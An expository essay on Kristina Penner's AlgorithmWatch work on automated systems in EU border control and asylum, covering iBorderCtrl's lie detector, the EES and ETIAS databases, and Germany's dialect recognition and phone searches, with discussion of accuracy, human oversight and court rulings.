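# Kristina Penner on Automated Systems in Migration, Asylum and Border Control

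## Kristina Penner's work and her approach to automated decisions

Kristina Penner wrote the European Union chapter of AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society* (2019), a survey of how authorities and companies in Europe hand decisions about people to software. The chapter ends with a critical account of the EU's linked border databases and of iBorderCtrl, a research project that tested automated lie detection for border control. Penner writes that the key question is "How much of our autonomy are we willing to cede to automated systems?" This leads her to ask whether people have the safeguards they need to understand what they are doing and to stay in charge of the process.

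Penner raises both questions while commenting on algo:aware, a European Commission project that studied areas where algorithmic decisions strongly affect citizens. The questions apply to job applicants and welfare claimants as much as to migrants, and borders come up mainly in the last four of the chapter's 22 pages. Penner gives her own opinion fairly rarely, and most of the chapter describes declarations, expert groups and laws. The objections to the border databases come mostly from people she cites, including the European Data Protection Supervisor (the EU's privacy watchdog) and the director of the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights.

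### Background and public work

In 2019 Penner was executive advisor at AlgorithmWatch, which describes itself in the Council of Europe's *Blind spots* as a non-profit research and advocacy organisation funded by private foundations and individual donors. Her research interests at the time included automated decisions in welfare systems and social scoring, the rating of citizens by their data. For the border analysis she drew on earlier research and counselling on how authorities implement European and German asylum law. She had also worked on conflict-sensitive journalism and on peace processes in the Philippines, and she holds a master's degree in international studies and peace and conflict research from Goethe University in Frankfurt. She was not trained as a computer scientist, and her chapter deals with what the systems are for, who objects to them and which rules apply, rather than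 with their code.

Penner wrote the EU chapter of the 2019 report and did additional editing on the whole report. Her other substantial text on migration is the EU chapter of AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020), which she wrote with Fabio Chiusi, that report's project manager. About three of the chapter's pages deal with borders, covering face recognition in the new databases, the end of iBorderCtrl, and the research projects that followed it. The chapter doesn't show which of them wrote which parts, so its claims belong to both.

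Two other items credited to Penner add little on this subject. AlgorithmWatch's *Atlas der Automatisierung* (2019), a guide to automated decisions in Germany, includes an unsigned passage on asylum and border software and lists Penner as one of seven contributors. In May 2019, she and Matthias Spielkamp, the editor of *Automating Society*, gave a talk titled "Citizen Scoring in the EU" at re:publica, a Berlin conference on digital society. The abstract, which Thiel and Gießler (2019) reprinted in *re:publica 2019*, mentions welfare fraud, children at risk of neglect, and care for elderly or disabled people, but not migration.

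That leaves roughly seven pages on migration, about half of them written with a co-author. AlgorithmWatch has kept working on the subject, but Chiusi was leading its later project on borders, "Automation on the Move", when Lea (2024) interviewed him for *AI at Europe's borders*. The project's publications are therefore not evidence of Penner's views.

### What a five-day survey can establish

The 2019 report covers 12 of the EU's then 28 member countries, plus the EU level. AlgorithmWatch produced it with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, and closed the text on 30 November 2018. Each contributor had about five days to look into the same questions: how society discusses automated decisions, what regulation people have proposed, which bodies exercise oversight, and which systems are already running. According to the introduction, that was not enough time to do investigative research,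 keep pressing companies and authorities that refused to answer, or file freedom-of-information requests, which oblige public bodies to release documents.

Research on this scale can establish that a system exists, who pays for it, what its makers say it does, and what critics had said in public by late 2018. This information was useful because the European debate then relied heavily on American cases, such as software that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend, and AlgorithmWatch wanted to supply European ones.

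The survey can't establish how well a system works. That would take test data, internal evaluations and some record of how often staff overrule the software, and a developer's website rarely offers any of these. When Penner reports an error rate for a border tool, the figure comes from the tool's developers or from press coverage, and she had no means of checking it. The survey also can't establish how common such systems are, because the contributors argued a good deal over whether examples fitted the definition and usually included them when there was latitude. AlgorithmWatch itself calls the result an "explorative study", which seems right.

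Later work shows what the missing requests might have produced. *iBorderCtrl*, AlgorithmWatch's profile of the project, draws on two project documents that the organisation obtained from the EU's Research Executive Agency through access requests. These documents gave more detail on the risk-assessment software. *Automating Immigration and Asylum* (2023), a survey from the research project Algorithmic Fairness for Asylum Seekers and Refugees (AFAR), includes an online questionnaire and a list of freedom-of-information requests. But more time would not have guaranteed answers. In the introduction to the 2020 report, Chiusi wrote that researchers and journalists had struggled to get any meaningful data on the systems they were studying.

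### What counts as an automated decision

Penner uses a definition that Brigitte Alfter, Ralph Müller-Eiselt and Spielkamp set out in the introduction to the 2019 report. They prefer the term automated decision-making, or ADM, to "artificial intelligence". In an ADM procedure, someone delegates a decision, partly or completely, to another person or organisation, who then uses an automatically executed model to act on it. At a border, for example, a ministry that wants to screen travellers might give the job to an agency, which runs a model that turns each traveller's data into a score. The score then determines who walks through and who waits for questioning. The ministry has handed over the execution, and Alfter, Müller-Eiselt and Spielkamp want attention on that step. The definition also includes "decision support systems", which only advise a human official.

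They object to the term "artificial intelligence" partly because nobody agrees on what it covers. The word "intelligence" also suggests a human-like will that machines do not have, which makes it easy to forget who chose to use them. And the term leaves too much out. A checklist that adds two points for a certain nationality and three for a missing hotel booking would not count as AI under most definitions, yet it could stop someone from travelling. Penner similarly observes in her own chapter that EU institutions talk about AI, but many of their debates turn out to concern ADM systems.

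Alfter and her two co-authors define a "system" very broadly. Their definition includes the decision-making model (the rule for turning facts about a person into an outcome), the code that carries out the rule, and the data. It also includes the political and economic setting, such as the choice to use a system at all, who developed it, and how the authority bought and deployed it. Their example is SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. They ask whether the use of the data is legal and whether the model is biased. They also ask why the government wanted the system, whether because budget cuts had left too few case workers or because it aimed to push poor people into low-paid jobs.

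Under ETIAS, a scheme the EU had planned but not yet started when Penner wrote, visa-exempt travellers are to apply for permission before their trip, and software is to compare their details with security databases. Ann-Charlotte Nygård of the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, whom Penner and Chiusi quote in the 2020 chapter, pointed out that some countries convict people for being gay. The software could correctly match a traveller to an accurate record of such a conviction and still class them as a security risk, because somebody decided that a foreign conviction is a sign of danger. Measuring the software's accuracy would not reveal this problem. Nygård wanted experts from several disciplines to audit the algorithms for discrimination.

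An officer with a paper file could apply the same bad rule, so a definition this wide has a drawback: it mixes criticism of a policy with criticism of a tool. But software applies the rule to every applicant in the same way before any official has looked at the person, and an officer who would have disregarded the old conviction may never get the chance. In practice, Penner still considers accuracy alongside these broader questions. She calls the scientific accuracy of lie detectors a "fundamental question" and criticises the small, mostly white and male group on which the iBorderCtrl researchers tested theirs.

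Her colleagues have taken the argument further than she did. AlgorithmWatch's *How to Rethink Tech in Migration* asks who benefits from digital border control and whether such systems, however accurate, spread the assumption that migrants are a security risk. The 2019 introduction, which has three authors, is milder and says that it depends whether automation is a bad thing.

### The human in the loop

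Authorities often respond to worries about automation by saying that a person makes the final decision. In this arrangement, usually called a "human in the loop", the system produces a score, a match or a recommendation, and an official reviews it and formally decides. Whether the official is in control depends on their time, information and freedom to disagree. An officer who sees only a red light and has thirty seconds per traveller can do little but obey it. An officer who can see why the light is red, has other evidence and faces no trouble for disagreeing is better able to overrule it.

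In her discussion of data protection law, Penner cites a study published by the Bertelsmann Stiftung and notes that people may apply automated decisions without being aware of it, or follow a system's recommendations unquestioningly. This is why it matters that the ADM definition includes advisory systems. A narrower definition would exclude a whole procedure if a person signed off at the end. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is narrower in this way, since its Article 22 restricts only decisions based solely on automated processing. Researchers now study which decisions in migration and asylum cases should count as automated. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, offers a taxonomy of automated decisions for analysing their effects on fundamental rights.

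### How a border check and an asylum claim proceed

A border check determines whether a person may enter. For a third-country national, meaning someone who is not a citizen of an EU member state, it begins before the journey if the person needs a visa. The EU designed ETIAS to add a similar step for those who don't need one. At the crossing point, an officer examines the passport, confirms that it belongs to the traveller, and searches databases for alerts such as an entry ban or a stolen document. The officer may also ask about the purpose of the trip, its length and how the traveller will pay for it. Most people go through within minutes. Others go to a second, longer inspection, and some of them are refused entry, a decision they can appeal.

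Software can be used at each of these points. Before departure, it can compare an application with databases and estimate risk. At the border, it can match a face to a passport photograph, as the automated EasyPASS gates at some German airports already did when AlgorithmWatch compiled its atlas. It can also combine several results into a risk score that indicates whom the officer should stop. The officer still decides about entry, but the score largely determines who faces suspicion. iBorderCtrl was an attempt to cover both stages, with an interview at home and further checks on arrival.

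To decide an asylum claim, an authority has to judge what would happen to the person if they had to go back. Someone can make the claim at the border or inside the country. The authority registers the applicant, takes fingerprints and a photograph, and checks whether another member state is responsible for the case. If not, the applicant attends a personal interview and explains why they left and what they fear. Applicants often have few documents and may lack even a passport, so the case worker has to judge whether the account is believable and fits what is known about the country. Tse (2025), in *The life-changing risks of AI replacing human reasoning*, describes the result as a careful judgement of whether the person has a legitimate fear and faces a risk of persecution on return. A rejected applicant can challenge the decision in court.

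Derya Ozkul, a sociologist at the University of Warwick who worked on the AFAR project, told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that no automated system was deciding asylum claims in Europe. The tools are used in the steps around the decision. EUROPEUM, a think tank in Prague, lists their possible uses as triaging claims (for example, separating cases that look simple from those that need a longer examination), processing them and assessing them. Germany uses software mainly to check applicants' identities. Hahn (2022) writes in *Digitale Identifikationssysteme und das Recht auf Privatsphäre im Asyl-Kontext* that the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) has used IT systems to help with this since 2017. They include dialect recognition and phone analysis.

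In an asylum case, an identity check is often more than a preliminary step. Suppose an applicant without papers says she comes from Aleppo, but a program classifies her Arabic as coming from somewhere else. A case worker will still conduct the interview and sign the decision. But if the case worker believes the program, the danger she describes in Aleppo is no longer relevant, and she appears to have lied about where she was born. A traveller wrongly flagged by a border system can sometimes correct the error by producing a document. This applicant has only her own account, which the program's result gives the case worker a reason to disbelieve.

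## Screening travellers before they arrive: iBorderCtrl and the EU's linked databases

iBorderCtrl's lie detector would have put travellers in much the same position as that applicant. If the software marked them as deceptive, they could have done little in response except repeat their answers.

The project ran from September 2016 to August 2019, and the EU paid its whole budget of about €4.5 million. Its 13 partners included the Hungarian police, the Latvian border guard, several technology companies and Manchester Metropolitan University, where researchers built the lie detector. The partners wanted to speed up checks at land borders and help guards pick out the travellers worth questioning. Trials with volunteers were under way in Hungary, Greece and Latvia when Penner wrote her chapter for AlgorithmWatch.

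### From the webcam to the border guard

In Penner's account, a third-country national first registers online from home and uploads pictures of a passport, a visa and proof of funds. A computer-animated border guard, adapted to the traveller's gender, ethnicity and language, then asks questions over the webcam. While the traveller answers, the Automatic Deception Detection System (ADDS) analyses small facial movements and estimates how likely the person is to be lying. According to project documents that AlgorithmWatch later obtained, the application then sends the traveller a QR code to show at the border.

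At the border, a guard scans the code and the other tools run. One compares the face from the interview with the passport photograph and with pictures from earlier crossings. Others check fingerprints and palm vein patterns, and examine the documents for signs of forgery. Another searches official databases and social media, which in the trials meant Twitter data from travellers who had consented. The risk-assessment tool then combines the results into one risk score, and the guard takes over from the software only after that.

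The developers describe this score as "a weighted combination of components". Penner quotes no formula, but the simplest calculation that fits the phrase is a weighted sum:

R = Σ wᵢrᵢ

R is the traveller's overall risk score. The letter i stands for any one component, such as the interview or the document check. rᵢ is the risk that component estimates, and wᵢ is its weight, or how much the designers let it count. The software multiplies each risk by its weight and adds up the results (Σ).

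The weights can affect whether a traveller is checked thoroughly. Suppose, for illustration, that each component gives a risk between 0 and 1, and that a traveller gets 0.8 for the interview, 0.1 for the documents, 0.1 for the face match and 0 for the databases. If the interview has a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each, the score is 0.36. If the interview has a weight of 0.1 and the others 0.3 each, the score is 0.14. With a threshold of 0.3, the traveller would get a thorough check only under the first set of weights.

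### Penner's objections and the developers' reply

Penner's first objection concerns the science, but she doesn't discuss the research. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019) do so in *The politics of deceptive borders*. They find that ADDS works only if people who plan something illegal lie about it, lying makes them anxious, and the anxiety produces facial movements that are the same for everyone and that a webcam can record. Honest people also get nervous when an official questions them, and may work just as hard to look sincere. ADDS also recorded at only 30 frames per second, whereas researchers typically film these facial movements at 200. The movements last between 1/25 and 1/5 of a second, so the shortest would appear in only one or two frames of an ADDS recording.

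More recent research doesn't support detecting lies from behaviour either. In a 2024 paper quoted by AlgorithmWatch, Kristina Suchotzki and Matthias Gamer write that no behavioural cue reliably separates liars from people telling the truth. They use iBorderCtrl as an example of what goes wrong when developers neglect theory.

Penner's second objection is to the test group of 32 people, which included 22 men and only 10 people with an Asian or Arab background. She sees a risk of racial bias because the system was meant for travellers from outside the EU.

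The details of the experiment make the small sample look worse. The participants were playing roles. Those in the deceptive group got a false identity and a short life story, and packed a suitcase with a prohibited item, such as soap powder standing in for drugs. Everyone answered 13 questions. The software turned the video into 86,586 sets of 38 numbers, which recorded the person's gender and things like blinking, reddening of the face and head movements, but all of these sets came from the same 32 people.

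To see whether ADDS worked on people it hadn't been trained on, the researchers ran nine rounds of tests. In each round, they trained it on 30 people and tested it on the remaining two, one liar and one honest person. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik report that it was right 73.7% of the time for liars and 75.6% for honest participants. Accuracy varied widely among the nine liars, from 100% for five of them to 10% for another. When the researchers let the same people appear in both the training data and the test, accuracy rose to about 95%. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik reject that second test as a measure of performance, and they think the model probably fitted its training data too closely. The gap between the two tests suggests that ADDS had learned more about particular faces than about lying.

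Penner's third objection concerns economic interests, which the scientists said EU funding kept out of the project. She contrasts this with a "success story" in which the Commission said that the partners were likely to benefit from a growing European security market, predicted to be worth €128 billion by 2020. Documents that emerged later support her. In one, which AlgorithmWatch obtained, the consortium states that industry was the main developer and that the aim was to get "real products on the market". The Commission told Reuters in 2021 that it had not expected the project to deliver ready-made products.

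Penner quotes the developers' reply that nobody should expect 100% accuracy from an AI lie detector. The developers point out that ADDS is one of several components, each with its own risk estimate, and that a human makes the decision. They therefore consider it "highly unlikely" that the whole system would amount to pseudoscientific border control.

This is a fair point about forged passports and police alerts, which are evidence whatever the interview shows. But an honest traveller with valid papers should get a risk close to zero from every other component, so only the interview can raise their score. The other tools therefore offer that person little protection unless the interview's weight is small. Outsiders can't check whether it is. In the documents released so far, officials have blacked out passages including the consortium's proposed risk thresholds.

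### What 75% accuracy would mean at a border

A test that is right three times out of four can still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags. Suppose that 10,000 travellers take the interview, that 1% of them lie, and that the test is 75% accurate for liars and honest people alike. It flags 75 of the 100 liars and misses the other 25. It also wrongly flags a quarter of the 9,900 honest travellers, or 2,475 people. The guards then have 2,550 people to question, of whom only 75, about 3%, have lied.

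The result depends heavily on how common lying is. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik ran the same kind of calculation with the published accuracy rates and assumed that 5% of travellers lie, in which case about 14% of those flagged would be lying. Roughly one traveller in four would have to be lying for a flag to be right even half the time.

The example above doesn't apply directly to iBorderCtrl, because the 75% that Penner gives is the average accuracy of its judgement on a single question rather than of its final verdict on a traveller. If the errors on 13 questions were independent and the software went with the majority, it would be right about 98% of the time. In the example, it would then flag about 98 liars and 240 honest people. That would be a far better test, but most of the people it flagged would still be honest.

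However, the errors don't look independent. If the rates from the nine test pairs are shares of each person's answers, a majority rule would have been right about seven of the nine liars and six of the nine honest participants, with two ties, which is no real improvement on 75%. Nine pairs are too few to be sure, but they suggest that when the software misjudges one of a person's answers, it is likely to misjudge the next one too.

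### The border test and the court case

The Intercept's *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers* describes a journalist's trial of the system in 2019. She took the interview before crossing from Serbia into Hungary and answered every question honestly. The software classed four of her 16 answers as false and scored her 48 out of 100. The Hungarian policeman who looked at the result said further checks were needed, but he didn't carry them out. She saw her result only after filing a request under European privacy law.

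One traveller's results can't establish an error rate, but a 25% error rate per question would produce four wrong results out of 16 on average, so she need not have been unlucky. The system sorted people into medium and high risk by the number of answers it classed as false. If four were enough for a flag, and errors were independent, about 60% of honest travellers would get one.

The Intercept also asked Giovanni Buttarelli, then the European Data Protection Supervisor, about the software, and he worried that it might discriminate by ethnic origin. According to the project's website, problems of discrimination "cannot occur" because the test was voluntary. That argument applies at most to the trials because, as Penner notes, the developers themselves accepted that real border checks could not rely on consent and would need a legal basis that did not exist.

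In March 2019 Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party politician, sued to obtain the project's documents on ethics, legality and reliability. The EU's General Court ruled on 15 December 2021 (case T-158/19). By Breyer's account, the judges granted access to passages that discuss such technology in general, but ruled that information about iBorderCtrl's own tools, including their false positives and the risk of discrimination, could be withheld to protect commercial interests. Breyer appealed, and on 7 September 2023 the Court of Justice refused full access (case C-135/22 P). Because the case concerned only access to documents, neither court decided whether the lie detector worked or whether a state could lawfully use it.

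The lawsuit led to the release of about 45 documents, most of them heavily redacted. AlgorithmWatch later repeated Breyer's request and got parts of seven more. The results of the border trials are still missing, and they may not include an error rate. According to Breyer, the EU's home affairs commissioner admitted in answer to his parliamentary questions that the project had not calculated one, either overall or for particular groups. If so, the small laboratory experiment that Penner criticised in 2019 remains the main evidence on accuracy.

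### How the linked databases work

iBorderCtrl never became a working border system, but its partners saw it as a step towards something larger. In a progress report that AlgorithmWatch obtained, they wrote that it already had many features planned for two new EU databases, and that it "paves the way" for linking the EU's systems. Penner makes the same connection by placing her account of the project directly after her account of the databases.

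The EU built its older databases for separate purposes. The Visa Information System holds visa applications, the Schengen Information System holds alerts on wanted people and stolen documents, and Eurodac holds the fingerprints of asylum seekers. The EU agency eu-LISA runs all three. Interoperability means linking such systems so officials can search them together. An officer who enters one set of fingerprints can then learn whether the same person appears in another database, perhaps under another name. When Penner wrote, the EU was adding three more systems: a register of third-country nationals with criminal convictions (ECRIS-TCN), the Entry/Exit System (EES) and ETIAS.

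EES replaces passport stamps. It records the passport details, facial image and fingerprints of third-country nationals on short stays, along with the date of each entry and exit. It flags anyone who stays more than 90 days in any 180-day period, and helps guards spot people travelling under a false identity. Consular officers can also use it, and Penner points out that police forces and Europol, the EU's police agency, have access too. A border guard handles any flag, and a traveller who is refused entry can appeal, as after any other border check.

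ETIAS screens visa-exempt travellers earlier, before they set out. According to AARP's *5 Things to Know About ETIAS, Likely Delayed to 2027*, applicants have to give their passport details, address, education, occupation, criminal convictions and past travel to conflict zones. AARP also mentions health conditions, but the European Union's *ETIAS Info Pack* (2023) lists this among common media mistakes and states that applicants don't have to provide medical information.

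The software searches a special watchlist as well as the EU's databases. According to Penner, a match in a security database or a "yes" to one of the background questions triggers a closer look. The 2018 regulation that set up ETIAS adds a third trigger. Under its screening rules, software compares applicants with risk indicators that officials can build from age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. This is profiling in the full sense, because it can flag a person who has no record in any database.

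If the checks produce no hits, the applicant should have an answer within minutes. The Connexion's *What is Etias and who does it affect?* gives 96 hours as the normal limit, with up to 30 more days if the authorities want an interview. When a hit needs a decision, staff at a national ETIAS office review the case by hand and approve or refuse it. According to IDPC's *European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS)*, a guide from Malta's data protection authority, a refused applicant gets an email with the grounds and the name of the responsible authority, and can appeal under the law of that authority's country. ETIAS thus formally provides for human review and appeal, both of which Penner describes in a footnote.

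A match with a stolen passport or an entry ban is also easier to contest than a lie detector's result, because there is a record to check. An applicant can prove, for example, that a conviction belongs to somebody else. The risk indicators are closer to iBorderCtrl in this respect, because an applicant flagged for being a 25-year-old man from a particular city has no false record to correct.

### The objections Penner relays

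Penner cites Marie-Christine Vergiat, then a French member of the European Parliament, who said that a "presumption of irregularity" was replacing the presumption of innocence. This fits ETIAS well, because every visa-exempt traveller has to pass a security screening even when no one has a reason to suspect them. A defender could answer that visa applicants have always faced this, and that no one has a right to enter a foreign country. That answers the legal objection better than the practical one, because people who used to need only a passport now also have to pass a screening before they travel.

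Michael O'Flaherty, then director of the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, raised a more specific problem about "flagged" hits, where an official learns that a database has an entry on a person but not what the entry contains. He asked whether this knowledge might still influence decisions about the person. For example, a consular officer might see that a visa applicant appears in the register of convictions. The offence may be minor and old, but the officer knows only that an entry exists, and refusing the visa is the cautious choice.

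O'Flaherty also warned about discriminatory profiling. In his view, profiling doesn't in itself violate fundamental rights, but discriminatory profiling does, and linked databases make it more likely because an official or a model can draw on several kinds of sensitive data at once, including ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation. The ETIAS regulation forbids risk indicators based on such characteristics, but it allows nationality and city of residence, which together are a good indication of a person's ethnic background in many places.

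Buttarelli's office, the European Data Protection Supervisor, objected more broadly, writing that interoperability is "first and foremost a political choice" and that it saw a "clear trend to mix distinct EU law and policy objectives". An asylum seeker may give a fingerprint so that officials can work out which country handles the claim, and police may later use it in a search. Making the search more accurate doesn't settle whether that is acceptable. Penner writes that the Supervisor was following Vergiat's criticism, but the words she quotes are about mixing purposes and don't mention innocence.

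### Launch dates and the position in late 2026

Penner expected EES to be operational by 2020 and ETIAS to come into force in 2021. Both dates, like the EU's own plans at the time, were far too early. EES began in October 2025 and became fully operational on 10 April 2026, according to the European Commission's *A more secure, efficient and convenient way of travelling for non-EU nationals* (2026). However, after a grace period for the new checks ended on 6 September, officials informally allowed nine countries to put off the full checks with no end date, according to Liang (2026) in *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks*.

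EES had recorded more than 45 million border crossings and over 24,000 refusals by the end of March, or about one refusal for every 1,900 crossings, according to a Commission count cited in *Entry/Exit System (EES) Fully Operational Since 10 April 2026* (Wahl, 2026). Guards refuse people for many reasons besides lying, and some liars get through, so the refusal rate doesn't measure deception. But it gives no reason to think that the 1% in the earlier example was too low. If lying is rarer than that, an even larger share of the people a lie detector flags would be honest.

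ETIAS still isn't running. In March 2025 the European Commission (2025) announced that it would start in the last quarter of 2026. The official ETIAS website has since removed that date and now lists the system as "currently not in operation", with a date to be given several months before the launch, as quoted in The Connexion's *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes*. By mid-October Rowland (2026), in *ETIAS*, considered a launch in 2026 unlikely.

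Meanwhile the EU keeps adding digital border systems, and on 1 December 2026 its legislators reached a provisional deal on a digital travel application, according to the Council of the EU's *EU agrees on digital travel system to make travel easier* (2026). Because ETIAS has been delayed, nobody yet knows how many honest applicants its risk indicators will flag, or how often staff in the national offices will overrule those flags.

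## Dialect recognition and phone searches in German asylum cases

Germany's asylum office, the BAMF, has used dialect recognition and phone analysis since 2017, so these tools, unlike ETIAS, have results to examine. Penner's EU chapter doesn't discuss either tool. She also co-wrote the Germany chapter of AlgorithmWatch's 2019 report with Louisa Well, which covers credit scoring, video surveillance in Mannheim and the government's AI strategy but doesn't mention the BAMF. The main critics of the two tools are lawyers, migration researchers and refugee organisations, rather than Penner.

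### How DIAS classifies a voice

The BAMF uses its dialect software, DIAS, on applicants over 14 who have no identity papers, or whose papers look forged or illegally obtained. Juliane Beck describes the procedure in Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026). The test usually takes place when someone files an asylum claim, before the interview. A BAMF employee dials an internal number and hands the phone to the applicant, who describes a picture in their mother tongue for two to three minutes while the system records them.

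The software compares the recording with its language models, statistical summaries of how speakers of each dialect talk. It analyzes the person's pronunciation, how often each sound occurs, and sentence structure. One of its methods, i-vector analysis, turns a recording into a fixed-length list of numbers so that the software can compare recordings of different lengths. The BAMF built the models from its own recordings and from purchased ones, most of them from the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania.

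The software produces a report with a percentage for each dialect. In Beck's example, a recording is classified as 85% Gulf Arabic, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi. The case worker checks whether people speak the top dialect in the place the applicant claims to come from. If they don't, the case worker can prepare more pointed questions for the interview. The 85% describes how well the recording fits the Gulf model, not the probability that the applicant comes from the Gulf, which also depends on how many applicants come from there and who else speaks that way.

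DIAS at first covered five Arabic dialect groups: Maghrebi, Egyptian, Levantine, Iraqi and Gulf. In July 2022 the BAMF added Farsi, Dari and Pashto, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF’s controversial dialect recognition software*, but the agency stopped using the software for Pashto in April 2023.

According to Beck, the BAMF puts the recognition rate at "up to 85%". Even at 85%, the software gets about one speaker in seven wrong, which creates the same problem as the lie detector's false positives. Suppose nine in ten applicants are honest about their origin and every wrong classification seems to contradict them. Out of 1,000 people tested, 135 honest applicants would appear to be lying, along with at most 100 who really were. The 85% is the BAMF's own figure, and although a technical university in Nuremberg evaluated DIAS in 2024, nobody had published the results by June 2026.

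### Why a dialect does not establish a nationality

Even a correct result can mislead. People speak Levantine Arabic in Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and the Palestinian territories, so the label can't show that someone is Syrian. And in Deir ez-Zor, a city in eastern Syria, the local Arabic is close to that of Iraq. DIAS might rightly classify the speech of an applicant from there as Iraqi, and a case worker who expects Syrians to sound Levantine might then conclude that she had lied about her country.

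Beck adds that people may speak a minority dialect, or their speech may have changed after years in other countries. The BAMF says it uses DIAS only for people who speak one of the dialects in its models. But it often can't know this in advance, because it uses the software when it is unsure where someone comes from. The people it tests therefore probably include many who are hard to classify. If the BAMF measured its recognition rate on recordings of speakers whose dialects were easy to identify, the rate for these people would be lower.

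Mark Liberman, the linguist who directs the Linguistic Data Consortium, told AlgorithmWatch that there is no well-defined difference between a language and a dialect. Even in Italy, which has a long-established standard language, someone from the Abruzzo region who speaks the Italian taught in school sounds completely different from a neighbour who speaks the local dialect. As he understands it, Dari and Pashto are less standardised than Italian, and he called the idea of drawing sharp lines between spoken Persian, Dari and Pashto "probably pretty much hopeless".

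Liberman stressed that he is no expert on Persian languages, and his doubt fits some of these pairs better than others. Farsi, spoken in Iran, and Dari, spoken in Afghanistan, are varieties of one language. Pashto is a separate language and should be easier to tell apart from them, but the BAMF dropped it. The software still has to distinguish Farsi from Dari, where his objection is strongest and a mistake could misidentify an Afghan as an Iranian.

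Other governments are interested all the same. The German interior ministry named Austria, Finland, Norway, Sweden, Greece, Switzerland and Lithuania as participants in a pilot project on a common language test. But according to Beck, Germany was still the only country using such software in asylum cases in June 2026.

### What the BAMF finds on a phone

Applicants without a valid passport or substitute also have to hand over their phones and other devices, which software analyses for signs of where they come from. The software relies mainly on metadata, such as the country codes of the applicant's contacts and calls and the places where they took photos. It also estimates which languages they write in and summarises the results in a report. Case workers have to request the report, and a BAMF official with full legal training decides whether to release it.

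Phone searches often produce nothing useful. *The dangers and limitations of mobile phone screening in asylum processes* (Alajak, Ozkul and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2018, 26% of attempts to read a phone failed for technical reasons and 64% of the successful ones produced nothing useful, which leaves about 27 usable results per 100 phones. In the first quarter of 2019, the failure rate was 23% and the share without useful findings was 55%, leaving about 35 usable results per 100 phones. The paper refers readers to a study of the German practice by Anna Biselli and Lea Beckmann for the Society for Civil Rights (GFF), a Berlin organisation that brings cases on fundamental rights.

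Only 1% of the usable reports, 12 in all, contradicted what the applicant had told the BAMF. If the rate was 1% in both periods, the office searched roughly 300 to 400 phones for each contradiction it found.

The tool still has some value despite this low number, because a report that supports an applicant's account can help someone who has no papers. Phone searches may also miss some false claims, since a person who intends to deceive the office can bring a different phone. But an empty phone is poor evidence of deception, because honest people also change phones. One Syrian woman told Alajak and colleagues that she had bought a new phone before registering in Germany because she feared that officials would spy on her private conversations and pictures.

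A phone with plenty of data can also give a false impression. Many people the researchers spoke to in Germany and the Netherlands used second-hand phones and worried about what a previous owner might have left on them. Frequent calls to another country may only mean that the applicant's family has fled there. The researchers interviewed just 11 asylum seekers and refugees in Germany, so they can't say how common these problems are. They propose that applicants hand over a phone only if they think it will support their claim.

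### The court case over Farahnaz S.

In May 2019 an Afghan woman, whom the press calls Farahnaz S., applied for asylum in Germany. She had no passport but brought her marriage certificate and other documents. The BAMF took her unlocked phone for 44 minutes and ran its software on it, and a case worker soon asked for the results. A month later the office rejected her application. *Berlin court* (2021), a report by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, doesn't indicate that the phone data led to the rejection.

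She sued with the GFF's support, and the Berlin administrative court ruled in her favour on 1 June 2021. It found that the BAMF had no right to demand access to her data so early in the procedure, and that it had broken the law by storing the data unnecessarily. Lea Beckmann, then a lawyer at the GFF, took the ruling to mean that the whole practice was unlawful.

The BAMF appealed directly to the Federal Administrative Court in Leipzig and lost in February 2023. The judges ruled that the office may not routinely analyse phones at registration and must first try less intrusive methods, such as considering the documents and other information it already has. In Farahnaz S.'s case, it could have started with the papers she had brought. An amendment to the Asylum Act in February 2024 separated copying a phone's data from analysing them, so the office can copy the data early and decide later whether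 it needs to analyse them.

### Whether the software decides

Many applicants arrive without papers, and the BAMF justifies both tools on that basis. It has defended phone searches as necessary to prevent fraud and to help case workers decide. It expects DIAS to give an early indication of origin, so that interviewers know what to ask about. The BAMF also stresses that the software only assists, and that people weigh several sources of information before they decide. Applicants can object to the DIAS result at the interview and offer other evidence.

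The migration researcher Stephan Scheel, who published fieldwork on these tools in 2024, also questions the claim that machines now decide asylum cases. The phone figures support him, because searches that contradict so few applicants can't be determining most outcomes.

This is less reassuring for DIAS. Beck points out that, apart from the applicant's own statements, dialect is often the only reliable information about where they come from, so a case worker may have little else to check the software's result against. She reports that the BAMF can't say precisely how much weight the result gets in the final decision. Staff also get no proper training in how DIAS works or where it fails. In the Germany chapter, Penner and Well report that German data protection agencies had demanded that officials be able to explain the logic of the automated systems they use. The demand concerned public administration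 in general, but judging by Beck's account, the BAMF's case workers would struggle to meet it.

Outsiders have trouble checking the software too. The BAMF refused to release the pictures it shows applicants, and later its data protection risk assessment, arguing that people could use them to cheat. This is a plausible reason to withhold the pictures, since an applicant could rehearse a description in another dialect, but it is harder to see why it justifies withholding the whole risk assessment.

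### The draft AI Migration Administration Act

The German government now wants to go well beyond these two tools. On 29 July 2026 the cabinet adopted a bill on AI in migration administration (KIMVG in German), which would apply to visas and residence permits as well as asylum. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (2026), the version the government sent to the upper house in August, contains three main powers.

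First, authorities could use the personal data they have collected in these procedures to train and test AI systems or simpler software. Subject to safeguards, this includes sensitive data, such as religion, health or sexual orientation. Second, they could run software over completed cases to find patterns in past decisions, which the bill calls procedural monitoring. Third, they could automatically compare an applicant's statements with public information on the internet if they have specific reasons to doubt a statement that matters for the decision. An official would have to assess the result.

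The government's reasons are that applications keep rising, offices lack staff, and different offices apply the law differently. It expects software to make the work faster and more consistent, and says officials alone will make the decisions. In an earlier paper, *Künstliche Intelligenz in Visumverfahren und Migrationsverwaltung* (2025), the foreign and interior ministries also promised more security, for example by detecting smuggling networks.

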